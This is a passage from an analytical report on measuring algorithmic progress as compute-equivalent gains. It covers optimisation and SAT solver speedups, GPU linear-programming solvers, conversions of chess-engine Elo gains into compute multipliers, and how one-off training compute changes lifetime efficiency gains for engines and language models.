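The difference in period explains only part of the gap. Bixby marks a mature version of the dual simplex method in 1994 and a 1998 release that implemented decades of unused theory as milestones in the chain. Both came before Koch and colleagues' starting point. Progress in the direct comparisons also slows after 2002, although they use different collections of instances. But the Gurobi links in the chain show no such slowdown. They give a 43-fold gain in about eight years, almost as much as Koch and colleagues found in nineteen.

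There is good evidence that the treatment of unsolved instances affects the measured speedup. Koch and colleagues' factor of 50 excludes, by design, every instance that the old solvers could not finish in a day. Counting each of those failures as 24 hours raises the speedup to 335 and shortens the doubling time to 27 months. This is an upper limit on the doubling time for this benchmark, because the old solvers would have needed more than a day on those instances.

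Bixby's pace implies a speedup of 19,500 over all 240 instances. If the 91 instances that the old solvers could solve became 50 times faster, the other 149 must have become about 750,000 times faster. The old solvers would then have needed around two and a half years for a typical one of those 149. That could be right, since the search can grow exponentially, but nobody has run the old solvers long enough to check.

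The choice of test instances biases measured speedups in a known direction, but the size of the bias is unknown. Koch and colleagues note that discarding more of the easy instances raises the measured speedup. Bixby started from a library of 2,791 real-world models and removed 559 easy ones, 348 duplicates and 22 whose linear programs were too hard. Koch and colleagues also removed very easy instances, but from public collections. No published comparison applies both selection procedures to both collections, which would be needed to separate this effect from the others.

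Reported speedups between the same two releases also vary. Bixby put the gain from Gurobi 1.0 to 6.0 at 27.6-fold in 2015 and at 17.6-fold in 2017. On its website, Gurobi claims a 92-fold gain since version 1.1, and multiplying that by the CPLEX chain would give a total of about 2.7 million. These discrepancies hardly affect the doubling time, because the 1.6-fold difference between Bixby's figures is less than one doubling out of about twenty.

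The choice between 29,530 and 67.9 matters far more. Bixby says that current software on a machine from 1991 would solve a mixed-integer program about 300 times faster than software from 1991 on a current machine. With a software gain of 1.3 million, that implies a hardware gain of about 4,300. Replacing the CPLEX chain with Lodi's direct figure reduces the software gain to 67.9 × 43.2, or about 2,900, which makes the old software on the new machine faster.

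### Counting solved SAT instances

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) ran SAT solvers from 1996 to 2003 and from 2016 to 2019 on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. It used 200 instances and limited each run to 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory. As is usual in SAT competitions, it reported how many instances each solver finished.

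| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one of these three | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of these three | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer finished 106, 98 and 77 instances, and the old solvers on the new computer finished 76, 71 and 93. The new software has a slight advantage when solvers are compared individually, but both teams reach 124 when counting every instance that at least one member solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware, but caution that other solvers or instances might give a different result.

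These counts do not measure speedups, because they depend on how many instances a solver narrowly fails to finish within the time limit. All three old solvers ran on the same new computer, yet siege gained 56 instances from it and Grasp gained 3. Many instances that siege could not finish in 900 seconds on the old machine must have needed only a few times longer. Most of those that Grasp could not finish needed much more time than that, or perhaps more memory than was available.

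One can convert a difference in the number of instances solved into a speedup by estimating how much faster the old solver would have to run to solve as many as the new one. This requires knowing how many more instances the old solver would solve if it ran past the time limit. It also assumes that the speedup is the same on every instance, although two solvers that solve the same number may have solved different ones.

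The answer depends heavily on the first of these assumptions. Suppose the 2019 computer runs old solvers 20 times faster than the 1999 one, as Koch and colleagues found for a similar pair of machines. That is 4.3 doublings of speed, so siege solved 13 more instances per doubling and Grasp solved 0.7 more. On the old computer, Glucose solved 33 more instances than Grasp. At siege's rate, 33 instances correspond to 2.5 doublings, or a speedup of about 6. At Grasp's rate, they correspond to 48 doublings, or a speedup in the hundreds of trillions.

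The pooled counts allow a more sensible estimate. The old solvers on the old computer together solved 87 instances. Replacing either the computer or the solvers raises this to 124, so at this reference point the software gain was worth as much as the hardware gain. If the hardware gain was 20-fold over about 20 years, SAT solvers doubled in speed every four to five years. The Pentium III in this experiment had about half the clock speed of the one Koch and colleagues used, so the hardware gain was probably above 20-fold and the doubling time closer to four years. This rate of improvement is a little faster than in the competition results that Grace collected, and several times slower than in Bixby's series.

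The estimate holds only near that point. On the new computer, switching to new solvers raised the pooled count from 124 to 198 of the set's 200 instances, so it could hardly rise further. A set that is too easy understates progress, as does one that is too hard.

The software gain also depends on the machine. MapleSat19 won the main SAT competition of 2019 and solved the most instances on the 2019 computer. On the 1999 computer, it solved 29 fewer than Glucose, and fewer than siege solved on the 2019 computer. Fichte and colleagues are not sure why, but they suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. A runtime speedup on a single machine reflects both the quality of the two programs' algorithms and how well the programs suit that machine.

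### Seconds and operations

A program can become much faster without doing less arithmetic, because processors often spend more time fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a machine-learning example. It speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others. Standard code writes large intermediate tables to the graphics processor's main memory and reads them back. FlashAttention does the same calculation in small blocks that fit into faster memory, and during training it recalculates some values instead of storing them. It finishes much sooner than the standard code but performs slightly more operations, so it would look slightly less efficient in an operation count like Hernandez and Brown's.

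Solver developers have good reason to measure running time. Wright (2025), in *Optimization in Theory and Practice*, points out that the steps of an optimisation algorithm can differ greatly in the amount of computation they need, which is sometimes hard to bound. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of the computation required, and even a count of every operation would leave out memory traffic. But running time depends on the hardware, which became a serious problem for comparisons once linear-programming solvers moved to graphics processors (GPUs).

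A GPU carries out thousands of calculations at once, provided they all follow the same instructions. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used one. The established methods for linear programs repeatedly solve systems of equations in which almost all the coefficients are zero, a task GPUs handle badly. PDLP, a method from Google, avoids solving such systems. It takes many steps towards the solution, each requiring little computation. A step consists mainly of multiplying the constraint matrix by a vector, which is easy to divide among thousands of threads. Moving PDLP from an ordinary processor (CPU) to a GPU doesn't reduce the number of multiplications, but it can save a great deal of time.

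*Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) reports that a GPU solver called SHARDLP took 593 seconds on a route-planning problem with 1.2 billion variables, using eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The published time for Google's PDLP on a 32-core CPU was 21 hours, 128 times as long. SHARDLP's time rises to 933 seconds when loading and preparing the problem are included, which lowers the ratio to 81.

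The measured speedup also depends on which solver is the baseline. On a supply-chain problem, SHARDLP was 420 times faster than PDLP on a CPU but only 56 times faster than Gurobi, which was much the faster of the two CPU solvers. Measured against the fastest published CPU time for each problem, as Koch and colleagues would do, SHARDLP's speedup ranges from 9-fold to 145-fold across seven problems.

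These are very large instances, which suit GPUs. On more ordinary collections, the results from 2025 were mixed. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that in Mittelmann's benchmarks, a GPU version of PDLP called cuPDLP-C was 2.3 times slower than the best CPU solver in February 2025. Nvidia compared its GPU solver, cuOpt, with a leading CPU solver on Mittelmann's instances. It found cuOpt faster on 60% of the instances that both solved correctly, and more than ten times faster on 20%. In Gurobi's tests, CPU solvers remained faster on most models. The two companies' findings do not contradict each other, because they used different instances. Each company also sells or promotes a product that its result favours.

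These comparisons also depend on how much error the user accepts, because PDLP approaches the solution gradually and stops when the remaining error falls below a tolerance. Nvidia used a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes as typical of GPU solvers. *cuPDLPx* (2025) compares several versions of PDLP on 383 linear programs. At a tighter tolerance, the mean time for Gurobi's version rose from 7.1 to 17.8 seconds, and the number of programs it solved fell from 376 to 367.

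The same trade-off applies to newer GPU solvers. *H-PDLP* (2026) tests a solver of that name on 383 linear programs derived from MIPLIB and 49 from Mittelmann's benchmark. The mean times in seconds, without simplifying the problems first, were as follows.

| Solver | 383 MIPLIB problems | 49 Mittelmann problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's PDLP on a CPU | 36.4 | 334 |
| H-PDLP on a GPU, tolerance 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 | 10.7 |
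| H-PDLP on a GPU, tolerance 10⁻⁸ | 5.6 | 39.0 |

Relative to the same CPU times, the advantage on the MIPLIB problems is 19-fold at the looser tolerance and 6.6-fold at the tighter one, and on Mittelmann's problems it is 31-fold and 8.6-fold. H-PDLP also changes the algorithm, so these factors combine a software gain with a hardware gain. Neither these factors nor the SHARDLP results are runtime speedups as in the earlier studies, which ran both programs on the same machine. To measure such a speedup, researchers would have to compare successive GPU solvers on the same GPU at a fixed tolerance. Huang and colleagues mention one such step, a rewrite of cuPDLP in C that made it 50% faster.

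A faster approximate solution does not necessarily speed up mixed-integer programming. Bixby explains that the solver searches through many related subproblems, and to start the next one quickly it needs a particular kind of exact solution to the last, called a basis. Converting an approximate solution into a basis takes an extra stage that runs largely one step at a time. Huang and colleagues also consider GPU acceleration less feasible for mixed-integer programs because the subproblems need different calculations, while a GPU works best when all its threads do the same thing.

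## How chess strength is turned into a compute multiplier

A solver stops when it has the answer, so its running time shows how good it is. A chess engine uses whatever time the game allows, and a better engine plays better moves in that time. Engine developers therefore measure progress in Elo points. To convert an Elo gain into a speedup, one finds how much more thinking time the old engine would need to play as well as the new one. The result is a multiplier, like a compute-equivalent gain, but it applies to runtime compute instead of training compute.

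If one player's rating is d points above another's, the Elo formula predicts that the stronger player will take a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the points, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Thinking time does not appear in the formula. The link between the two comes from matches in which an engine plays a copy of itself that has more or less time. If every doubling of time adds c Elo points, a gain of ΔE points is worth a factor of

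G = 2^(ΔE/c).

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that if each doubling of compute adds a constant number of Elo points, c, then playing strength, expressed as odds, is a power law in compute. If c is 70, a value chess programmers often quote, each doubling of time multiplies the odds by 1.5. In practice c varies a great deal, so this factor does too.

### Elo against thinking time

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) measured the curve for Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a leading open-source engine. CCRL, an independent rating list, rated it at 3,302 points when it examined about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke had it play a copy of itself with half the thinking time, subtracted the measured drop in rating, and repeated the halving twelve times. The table keeps every second step, which smooths out some of the noise.

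| Positions per move | Elo | Gain from the last fourfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | |
| 17,100 | 2,439 | 536 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 363 |
| 273,100 | 3,030 | 228 |
| 1,092,300 | 3,205 | 175 |
| 4,369,100 | 3,268 | 63 |
| 17,476,400 | 3,302 | 34 |

Suppose a new engine is 97 points stronger than Stockfish 8 when both examine 1.09 million positions per move. Stockfish 8 needs 17.5 million positions per move to gain those 97 points, so the new engine's compute multiplier is 16. If the new engine has the same lead at 4,300 positions per move, where doubling the positions adds 335 points to Stockfish 8's strength, the multiplier is 2^(97/335), or 1.22. If the developers took two years to gain the 97 points, the doubling time would be six months by the first calculation and almost seven years by the second.

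The top of this curve is uncertain because Hippke played only 100 games per step there, compared with 1,000 lower down. Even if four games in five were draws, the 95% margin on 100 games would be about 30 points either way, which is more than the 14 points gained from the last doubling. The Stockfish developers' page of test results, *Useful data*, shows a steeper slope. In games of 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move, a copy with eight times as much thinking time won by 218 points, or 73 per doubling. The engine examines one or two million positions per move at these speeds. Hippke's last three doublings start from about that level and add only 62 points in all.

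The developers' results, like Hippke's, do show that the gains shrink as thinking time increases. In 10-second games, eight times the thinking time added roughly 390 points, or 130 per doubling. The gains also differ between engines. Hippke compared Stockfish 8 with an experiment on Houdini 3, an engine from 2013. Gains fell below 70 points per doubling at about 1 million positions per move for Stockfish 8, but only above 4 million for Houdini 3.

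In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found that, across chess programs built between 1957 and 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling. The Deep Blue team had assumed 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling, when planning the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A comparison across programs cannot replace the curve of a single engine, because newer programs had better algorithms as well as faster machines. A regression on computing power alone therefore counts some of the gains from better algorithms as gains from hardware. For this reason, the 88% of variation in strength that Thompson and colleagues attribute to computing power is probably too high.

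Search depth is an even less reliable basis for estimating a speedup. *Useful data* reports that Stockfish 10 examines about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49 plies (single moves by either side). Over the roughly six years between the two releases, that would mean a doubling in speed every eight months. But newer versions reach a given depth by skipping more of the possible continuations, so the two searches differ in quality and the ratio does not compare engines at equal strength.

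### Christiano's two matches

The factor depends on where one measures it, so a single number can mix two kinds of progress. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, separates better software from software that is better suited to bigger computers. Developers tune an engine for the machines of their day, so a modern engine may lead on a modern machine partly because the old engine wasn't designed to use so much compute.

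Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one, and offered prizes of up to $10,000 for running them.

1. The old engine runs on the hardware of its own time. How little compute does the new engine need to beat it?
2. The new engine runs on the hardware of its own time. How much compute does the old engine need to compete with it?

As an illustration, Christiano supposed that the new engine might win the first match with 1% of the old hardware, a factor of 100, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware in the second. The first factor of 100 would measure improvement on the task the old engine was built for, and the remaining factor of 100 would come from adaptation to larger machines. He expected ordinary estimates of software progress to fall between the two results, depending on the hardware used.

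He suggested the version of Fritz that won the 1995 computer world championship as the old engine and Stockfish, a 2021 tournament winner, as the new one. In the first match, the new engine should have no more memory than the old machine had. Opening books, endgame tables and learned evaluation rules should be left out, or at least measured separately, if producing them took more compute than the old engine's developers could have used. He also wanted both engines checked against a third, in case one happened to do well against the other.

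The two matches can show how much the gain depends on compute, but not why. A gap between the two factors could mean that developers adapted their software to new hardware, but it could also arise because some improvements save proportionally more the longer a program runs, whatever hardware they were designed for. For example, newer versions of Stockfish have a lower branching factor, so the number of positions grows more slowly with depth, and this advantage compounds in a longer search.

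The Stockfish developers have since collected data that come close to such a test for versions 14 and 17. Each pairing in *Useful data* consists of more than 70,000 games. When version 17 played 10-second games, version 14 was 7 points behind with 6 times as much time and 18 points ahead with 8 times as much, so it needed a little more than 6 times as much time to match version 17. When version 17 played 60-second games, version 14 was still 46 points behind with 8 times as much time. The developers give a factor of 16 for these longer games, which must be an extrapolation, since they list no match beyond 8.

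On these figures, Christiano's two questions have different answers for a budget of 60 seconds. Version 17 needs about 10 seconds to match version 14 at 60 seconds, a factor of 6, while version 14 needs about 16 minutes to match version 17 at 60 seconds, a factor of 16. At equal times, version 17 led by 165 Elo points in the 10-second games and 164 in the 60-second games, so almost the same lead corresponded to a factor of 6 at 10 seconds and 16 at 60 seconds. The two versions came out 38 months apart, which gives a doubling time of 15 months for the factor of 6 and less than 10 months for the factor of 16.

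The choice of openings changes the Elo gap much more than it changes these factors. The leads of 165 and 164 points come from unbalanced openings, which produce fewer draws. With balanced openings, version 17 led by 108 points in the shorter games and 72 in the longer ones. Version 14 needed about 5 times as much time to catch up in the shorter games, and the developers' draw-adjusted measure again suggests about 15 times as much in the longer ones. Measuring the extra time directly is therefore more reliable than converting a rating difference.

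When the Stockfish developers announced version 17, they told users of version 14 that they could analyse games "at least 6 times faster" at roughly the same quality. That matches the result for the shortest games. Even the 60-second games are so short that the Stockfish FAQ classes them as "bullet" chess. The factor may be even larger at tournament speeds, but these tests did not include games that long.

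### Old hardware and old engines

Hippke had run an experiment similar to Christiano's first match a year before the proposal. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8 played slower copies of itself and several older engines, which were used to calibrate the ratings. Hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine, then matched each limit to a processor speed and the year such processors appeared. At 68 million instructions per second, Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2,850, about Kasparov's level. A 486 processor from 1994 could run about 70 million. Three years later, Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose chess chips to play at about that level.

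From this, Hippke estimated that better software had saved two to three orders of magnitude of compute. The advantage shrank on the slowest machines, where no algorithm can do much, as one would expect if part of the gain depends on having a large computer.

Hippke estimated an error of about 20% in the compute figures and up to two years in the dates. But the 2021 version of the experiment, which used measured Stockfish speeds instead of general processor ratings, moved the date for Kasparov's level by three years, from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary PC engines reached that level around 2006.

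Even the later date depends on the time allowed per move. On Hippke's curve, 2,850 points correspond to about 83,000 positions per move. Hippke lists the 75 MHz Pentium of 1995 at 6,200 positions a second, so it would need 13 seconds per move. A traditional tournament game allows about three minutes, and with that much time an older PC might have reached the same rating. Memory limits could make the date later, because Hippke kept memory constant and old machines had much less.

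Christiano's second match was harder to run. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes Hippke's search for a strong 1990s engine that still worked with modern testing software. Versions of Fritz from before 2001 could not connect to that software, so Hippke used Rebel 6.0, which lost all 1,000 games against a then-current Stockfish. A score of zero gives no finite Elo difference, so the result showed only that the gap was very large.

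Hippke therefore compared two versions of Stockfish, number 3 from 2013 and number 13 from 2021. The older version received more and more time until the two were equally strong, which took about 32 times the compute, with an uncertainty of 30 to 35. Over eight years this gives

T = 8 × ln 2 / ln 32 = 1.6 years,

or about 19 months. Hippke also compared a good desktop processor from each year. The newer one examined 78 million positions a second and the older one 10 million, a gain of about 8, so hardware speed doubled roughly every 32 months. Counted in doublings, software contributed five of the eight.

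Giving Stockfish 3 the eightfold hardware gain raised its rating by 189 points. Hippke compared this with two estimates of the full gap between the versions, 379 and 631 points, and concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress and algorithms 50 to 70%. These percentages do not fit well with the direct match. If five doublings close the gap, as that match suggests, and each adds less than the one before, then an eightfold gain, which is three doublings, should close more than 60% of it. Either one of the measurements is inaccurate or the rating gaps do not apply to these matches.

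All the games were played at 30 seconds or less. Hippke assumed that the result would also hold for longer games, but later tests of Stockfish 14 and 17 make that doubtful, since the factor there more than doubled between 10-second and 60-second games. It is also slightly uncertain which version was tested, because Hippke's published example command starts Stockfish 14 instead of 13. The factor of 32 is an answer to only the second of Christiano's questions. Hippke did not measure how little compute Stockfish 13 would need to match Stockfish 3 on a 2013 machine, so the share due to adaptation remains unknown for this pair.

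### Ratings from self-play

The 631-point gap comes from the Stockfish project's own tests, in which new versions play old ones. The 379-point gap comes from CCRL, where each version plays many different engines. Hippke concluded that testing an engine against itself inflates its gains. This is probably because two versions of one engine judge positions in similar ways, so the one that searches better can exploit its advantage more consistently than against an unrelated opponent. Self-play may not explain all of the 252-point difference, since the two sources also use different openings and time controls.

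An Elo rating measures strength only relative to the group of players that produced it. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), which used chess engines to test coding agents, warns that 1,800 points on an engine list is not directly equivalent to 1,800 among human players. The same problem affects Hippke's dates for Kasparov's level, because Kasparov earned his rating against people, while Stockfish 8's starting value came from an engine list.

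Developers' figures and outside ratings still differ for recent versions. The Stockfish developers announced that version 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17. They had claimed the same gain for version 17 over version 16. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish versions at three time controls, the longest of which gives each player 2 minutes 24 seconds plus a little over a second per move.

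| Versions compared | Developers' figure | 8-second games | 60-second games | 144-second games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 to 17 | up to 46 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 17 to 18 | up to 46 | 31 | 10 | 27 |
| 14 to 17 | | 113 | 61 | 75 |
| 8 to 18 | | 521 | 348 | 356 |

"Up to" means the developers chose their most favourable test, so some of the difference comes from that choice. The Stockfish developers have since announced a further gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18.

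Most of the gains in this table are smaller in longer games, but the corresponding compute factors may not be. On the index, version 17 gained 113 points over version 14 in the shortest games and 61 in the 60-second games. The compute factor measured by the Stockfish developers rose from 6 to 16 over a similar range of time controls, because doubling the thinking time adds so few points in long games.

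### Epoch's series for Stockfish

Direct matches give a factor for one pair of versions. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, wanted a continuous series for their work on returns to research, so they converted Stockfish's whole Elo history. The project's volunteers test proposed changes and periodically measure the strength of the current version against an older release. In 2020, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, these periodic tests consisted of 40,000 games at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Erdil and colleagues collected 255 data points and converted an Elo gain of ΔE into an efficiency factor of

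A = exp(ΔE / 142.987).

This is the earlier formula with c set to 142.987 × ln 2, or 99 points per doubling. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the result as equivalent to additional computation time. A version 99 points stronger counts as twice as efficient, and one 198 points stronger counts as four times as efficient.

The constant very probably comes from a test of small speedups. *Useful data* states that a 1% speedup adds 1.43 points in 60-second games, which is 143 points per unit of the natural logarithm of the speedup. The developers recommend that rule only for speedups below about 5%, but Erdil and colleagues applied it to gains of hundreds of points, where it doesn't match the developers' own results. Under the rule, eight times the thinking time should add 143 × ln 8, or 297 points, but it added 218. Epoch's formula would convert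 those 218 points into a factor of 4.6 instead of 8.

The gains from Stockfish 3 to 13 show how much depends on the rating source and the slope.

| How the gain is converted | Factor | Doubling time over eight years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct match (Hippke) | 32 | 19 months |
| 631 points from self-play, 99 per doubling | 82 | 15 months |
| 379 points from CCRL, 99 per doubling | 14 | 25 months |
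| 631 points from self-play, 73 per doubling | 413 | 11 months |
| 379 points from CCRL, 73 per doubling | 37 | 18 months |

Combining the independent rating with the slope from the eightfold time test gives a result close to that of the direct match. This agreement provides some support for both, but one pair of versions is limited evidence, and the tests used different time controls.

Erdil and colleagues report that Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year. If this is a yearly increase, efficiency doubled every 19 months, which matches Hippke's figure. But their formulas use continuous growth rates, and a continuous rate of 55% gives a doubling every 15 months, the same as the second row of the table. Either way, the agreement with Hippke is weaker evidence than it seems, because two errors partly cancel. Self-play ratings overstate the gains, while a slope of 99 points per doubling of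 compute understates how much compute each point is worth.

They need not cancel equally in every period. In the developers' 5-second games, 20% more time added 38 points to Stockfish 7's rating but only 25 to Stockfish 15's, or 145 and 93 points per doubling. A 100-point gain would therefore be equivalent to multiplying thinking time by 1.6 for Stockfish 7 and by 2.1 for Stockfish 15. Using a constant conversion can make progress appear to slow down when only the amount of extra time equivalent to an Elo point has changed. The difference between conversions is larger for versions 14 and 17. Epoch's formula converts the 164-point lead in 60-second games into a factor of about 3, while the developers' factor is 16.

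Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that a single efficiency figure is a simplification. Their series also contains a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. In the conversion, they count this jump as a saving in thinking time and leave out the compute used to train the network.

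## How counting one-off computation changes the size of a gain

To count the compute that trained a network like Stockfish's, one adds up everything a system uses over its life. Suppose an old system needs one-off compute F_old and runtime compute R_old per use, and a new system with the same performance needs F_new and R_new. After n uses, the gain is

G(n) = (F_old + n × R_old) / (F_new + n × R_new).

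Before the first use, this is F_old / F_new, the ratio that studies of training compute report. As n grows, the one-off terms matter less and G approaches R_old / R_new, the runtime speedup. In between, it is a weighted average of the two ratios:

Suppose a method uses F units of computation once and R units on each of n runs. The new method then reduces total computation by a factor of G(n) = w × (F_old / F_new) + (1 − w) × (R_old / R_new), where w = F_new / (F_new + n × R_new) is the one-off share of the new method's computation. This overall gain is a weighted average of the one-off gain and the per-run gain, and it approaches the per-run gain as n grows.

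The weight w is the one-off share of the new system's total compute. If one ratio is above 1 and the other below 1, the better system depends on the number of uses. The two break even at

n* = (F_new − F_old) / (R_old − R_new).

For example, suppose the old system needs 100 units of one-off compute and 10 per use, and the new one needs 1,000 units and 1 per use. The ratio of old to new training compute is 0.1, and the runtime speedup is 10. The two systems have used the same total compute after 900 / 9 = 100 uses.

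| Uses | Old total | New total | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 200 | 1,010 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 10,100 | 2,000 | 5.05 |
| 10,000 | 100,100 | 11,000 | 9.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,100 | 1,001,000 | 9.99 |

The image classifier GoogLeNet is a real case in the opposite direction. It took 4.3 times less compute to train than AlexNet, but it needs 2.6 times as many operations to classify an image. If training on an image takes three times as many operations as classifying it, AlexNet's training took 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and GoogLeNet's 6.1 × 10¹⁶. GoogLeNet then uses less compute in total until each network has classified about 170 million images. After that AlexNet uses less, and G falls towards 1 / 2.6, or about 0.38.

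### Language models in use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, applied this kind of sum to language models. Many developers then followed the "Chinchilla" scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which gives the model size with the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. It recommends roughly 20 tokens of training data per parameter and takes no account of later use. Sardana and colleagues instead fixed the loss and minimised

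6 × N × D_train + 2 × N × D_use,

where D_use is the number of tokens the model reads and writes over its lifetime. A smaller model saves compute on every token it processes, but it needs more training data to reach the same loss.

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer saves 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17% of the total for training and use. The smaller model needs 1.2 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations per token, which comes to 2.4 × 10²² over 2 trillion tokens. The longer training must therefore have taken an extra 0.7 × 10²² operations, which the savings per token offset after about 580 billion tokens.

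To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data. It takes 29% more compute to train but 2.2 times less compute per token to run. Counting only training would therefore show a loss of efficiency and counting only runtime would show a 2.2-fold gain, while total lifetime compute falls by 28%, a 1.39-fold gain. Both models use the same training method, so none of this gain comes from a better algorithm.

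Sardana and colleagues checked the idea by training 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and loss kept falling across the whole range. They also found that a scaling law fitted at ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimates the benefit of very long training. The savings above are based on such a law, so they are probably somewhat too large.

Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. By the formula, using the model takes more compute than training it did after 45 trillion tokens. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating text, because a model generates one token at a time. On that assumption, generating just 0.9 trillion tokens takes as much chip time as the training did. In another of their cases, a standard 70-billion-parameter model needs only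 1.3% more operations than the model that needs the fewest, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest model.

The table uses spending figures to show how AI companies divide their compute. The figures come from Epoch AI, except those in the last row, which Tom's Hardware derived from Anthropic's share prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Company and period | Research and training | Serving users | Serving share |
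| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (from press reports) | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion for paying customers | at most 27% |

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025 and about half for serving users. The year before, research and training took the larger part. On these figures, serving users did not take more compute than research and training at any of the four companies. Anthropic's share may also reflect a shortage, since the company says demand exceeded its available compute.

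F is much smaller if it covers only the run that produced the released model, as it does in most studies of training efficiency. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put such runs at 9.6% of research and training compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, generated data and models that the companies never released. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 therefore cost about $480 million, out of $5 billion for all research and training compute. Epoch AI cites press reports that the company spent $1.8 billion on running its models that year, which is nearly four times the cost of the final runs but only about a third of the cost of all research and training compute.

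The same improvement gives a different gain under each definition of F. The table applies the formula to OpenAI's 2024 spending.

| Improvement | F = final runs only | F = all research and training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the compute for each answer | 1.65 | 1.15 |
| Halve the compute for the final runs | 1.12 | 1.04 |

These are ratios of dollar amounts for one calendar year. Denain and Wu warn that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so ratios of operations would differ.

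The two kinds of compute also overlap. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, consists largely of running the model, as does generating data for a successor. Anthropic's research and training figure also includes its staff's use of Claude. Using less compute per answer therefore reduces part of F as well as R, so the 1.15 in the table is probably too low.

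### Networks and tables in chess engines

Stockfish uses a small, fast network called NNUE. Its rival Leela Chess Zero uses a much larger network and examines far fewer positions. On 19 April 2026, the CCRL list rated Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

Hippke's 32-fold factor between Stockfish 3 and 13 excludes opening books and endgame tables but includes the effect of the neural network, which only Stockfish 13 has. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that the Stockfish network learned from an earlier version's evaluations of positions. Its one-off compute therefore includes the search that produced those evaluations as well as the training.

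Ruoss and colleagues built a similar dataset for their own experiment, which gives an idea of the scale. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate 15.3 billion moves for 50 milliseconds each, which adds up to 8,864 days, or 24 years, on one processor. The gain below assumes that Stockfish 13's network took the same processor time in total to produce, and that Stockfish 13 runs for 30 seconds per game where Stockfish 3 would need 960. It leaves out all other one-off compute.

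| Games played | Gain with the network's compute included |
| --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.12 |
| 1 million | 1.2 |
| 10 million | 9.0 |
| 100 million | 25 |
| 1 billion | 31 |

The break-even point is about 820,000 games. Producing the network could have taken far more or less computation than assumed. Only the ratio of F to n affects the gain, so if the network took ten times as much computation, each gain in the table would require ten times as many games.

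Developing Stockfish 3 also took one-off compute, and testing adds more with every version. If both sides use their full 60 seconds, a test of 40,000 games takes more than 1,300 hours of computing time, not counting the extra time per move. Developers use such tests to decide which changes to keep, so much of what looks like hand-written improvement also depends on a lot of computing.

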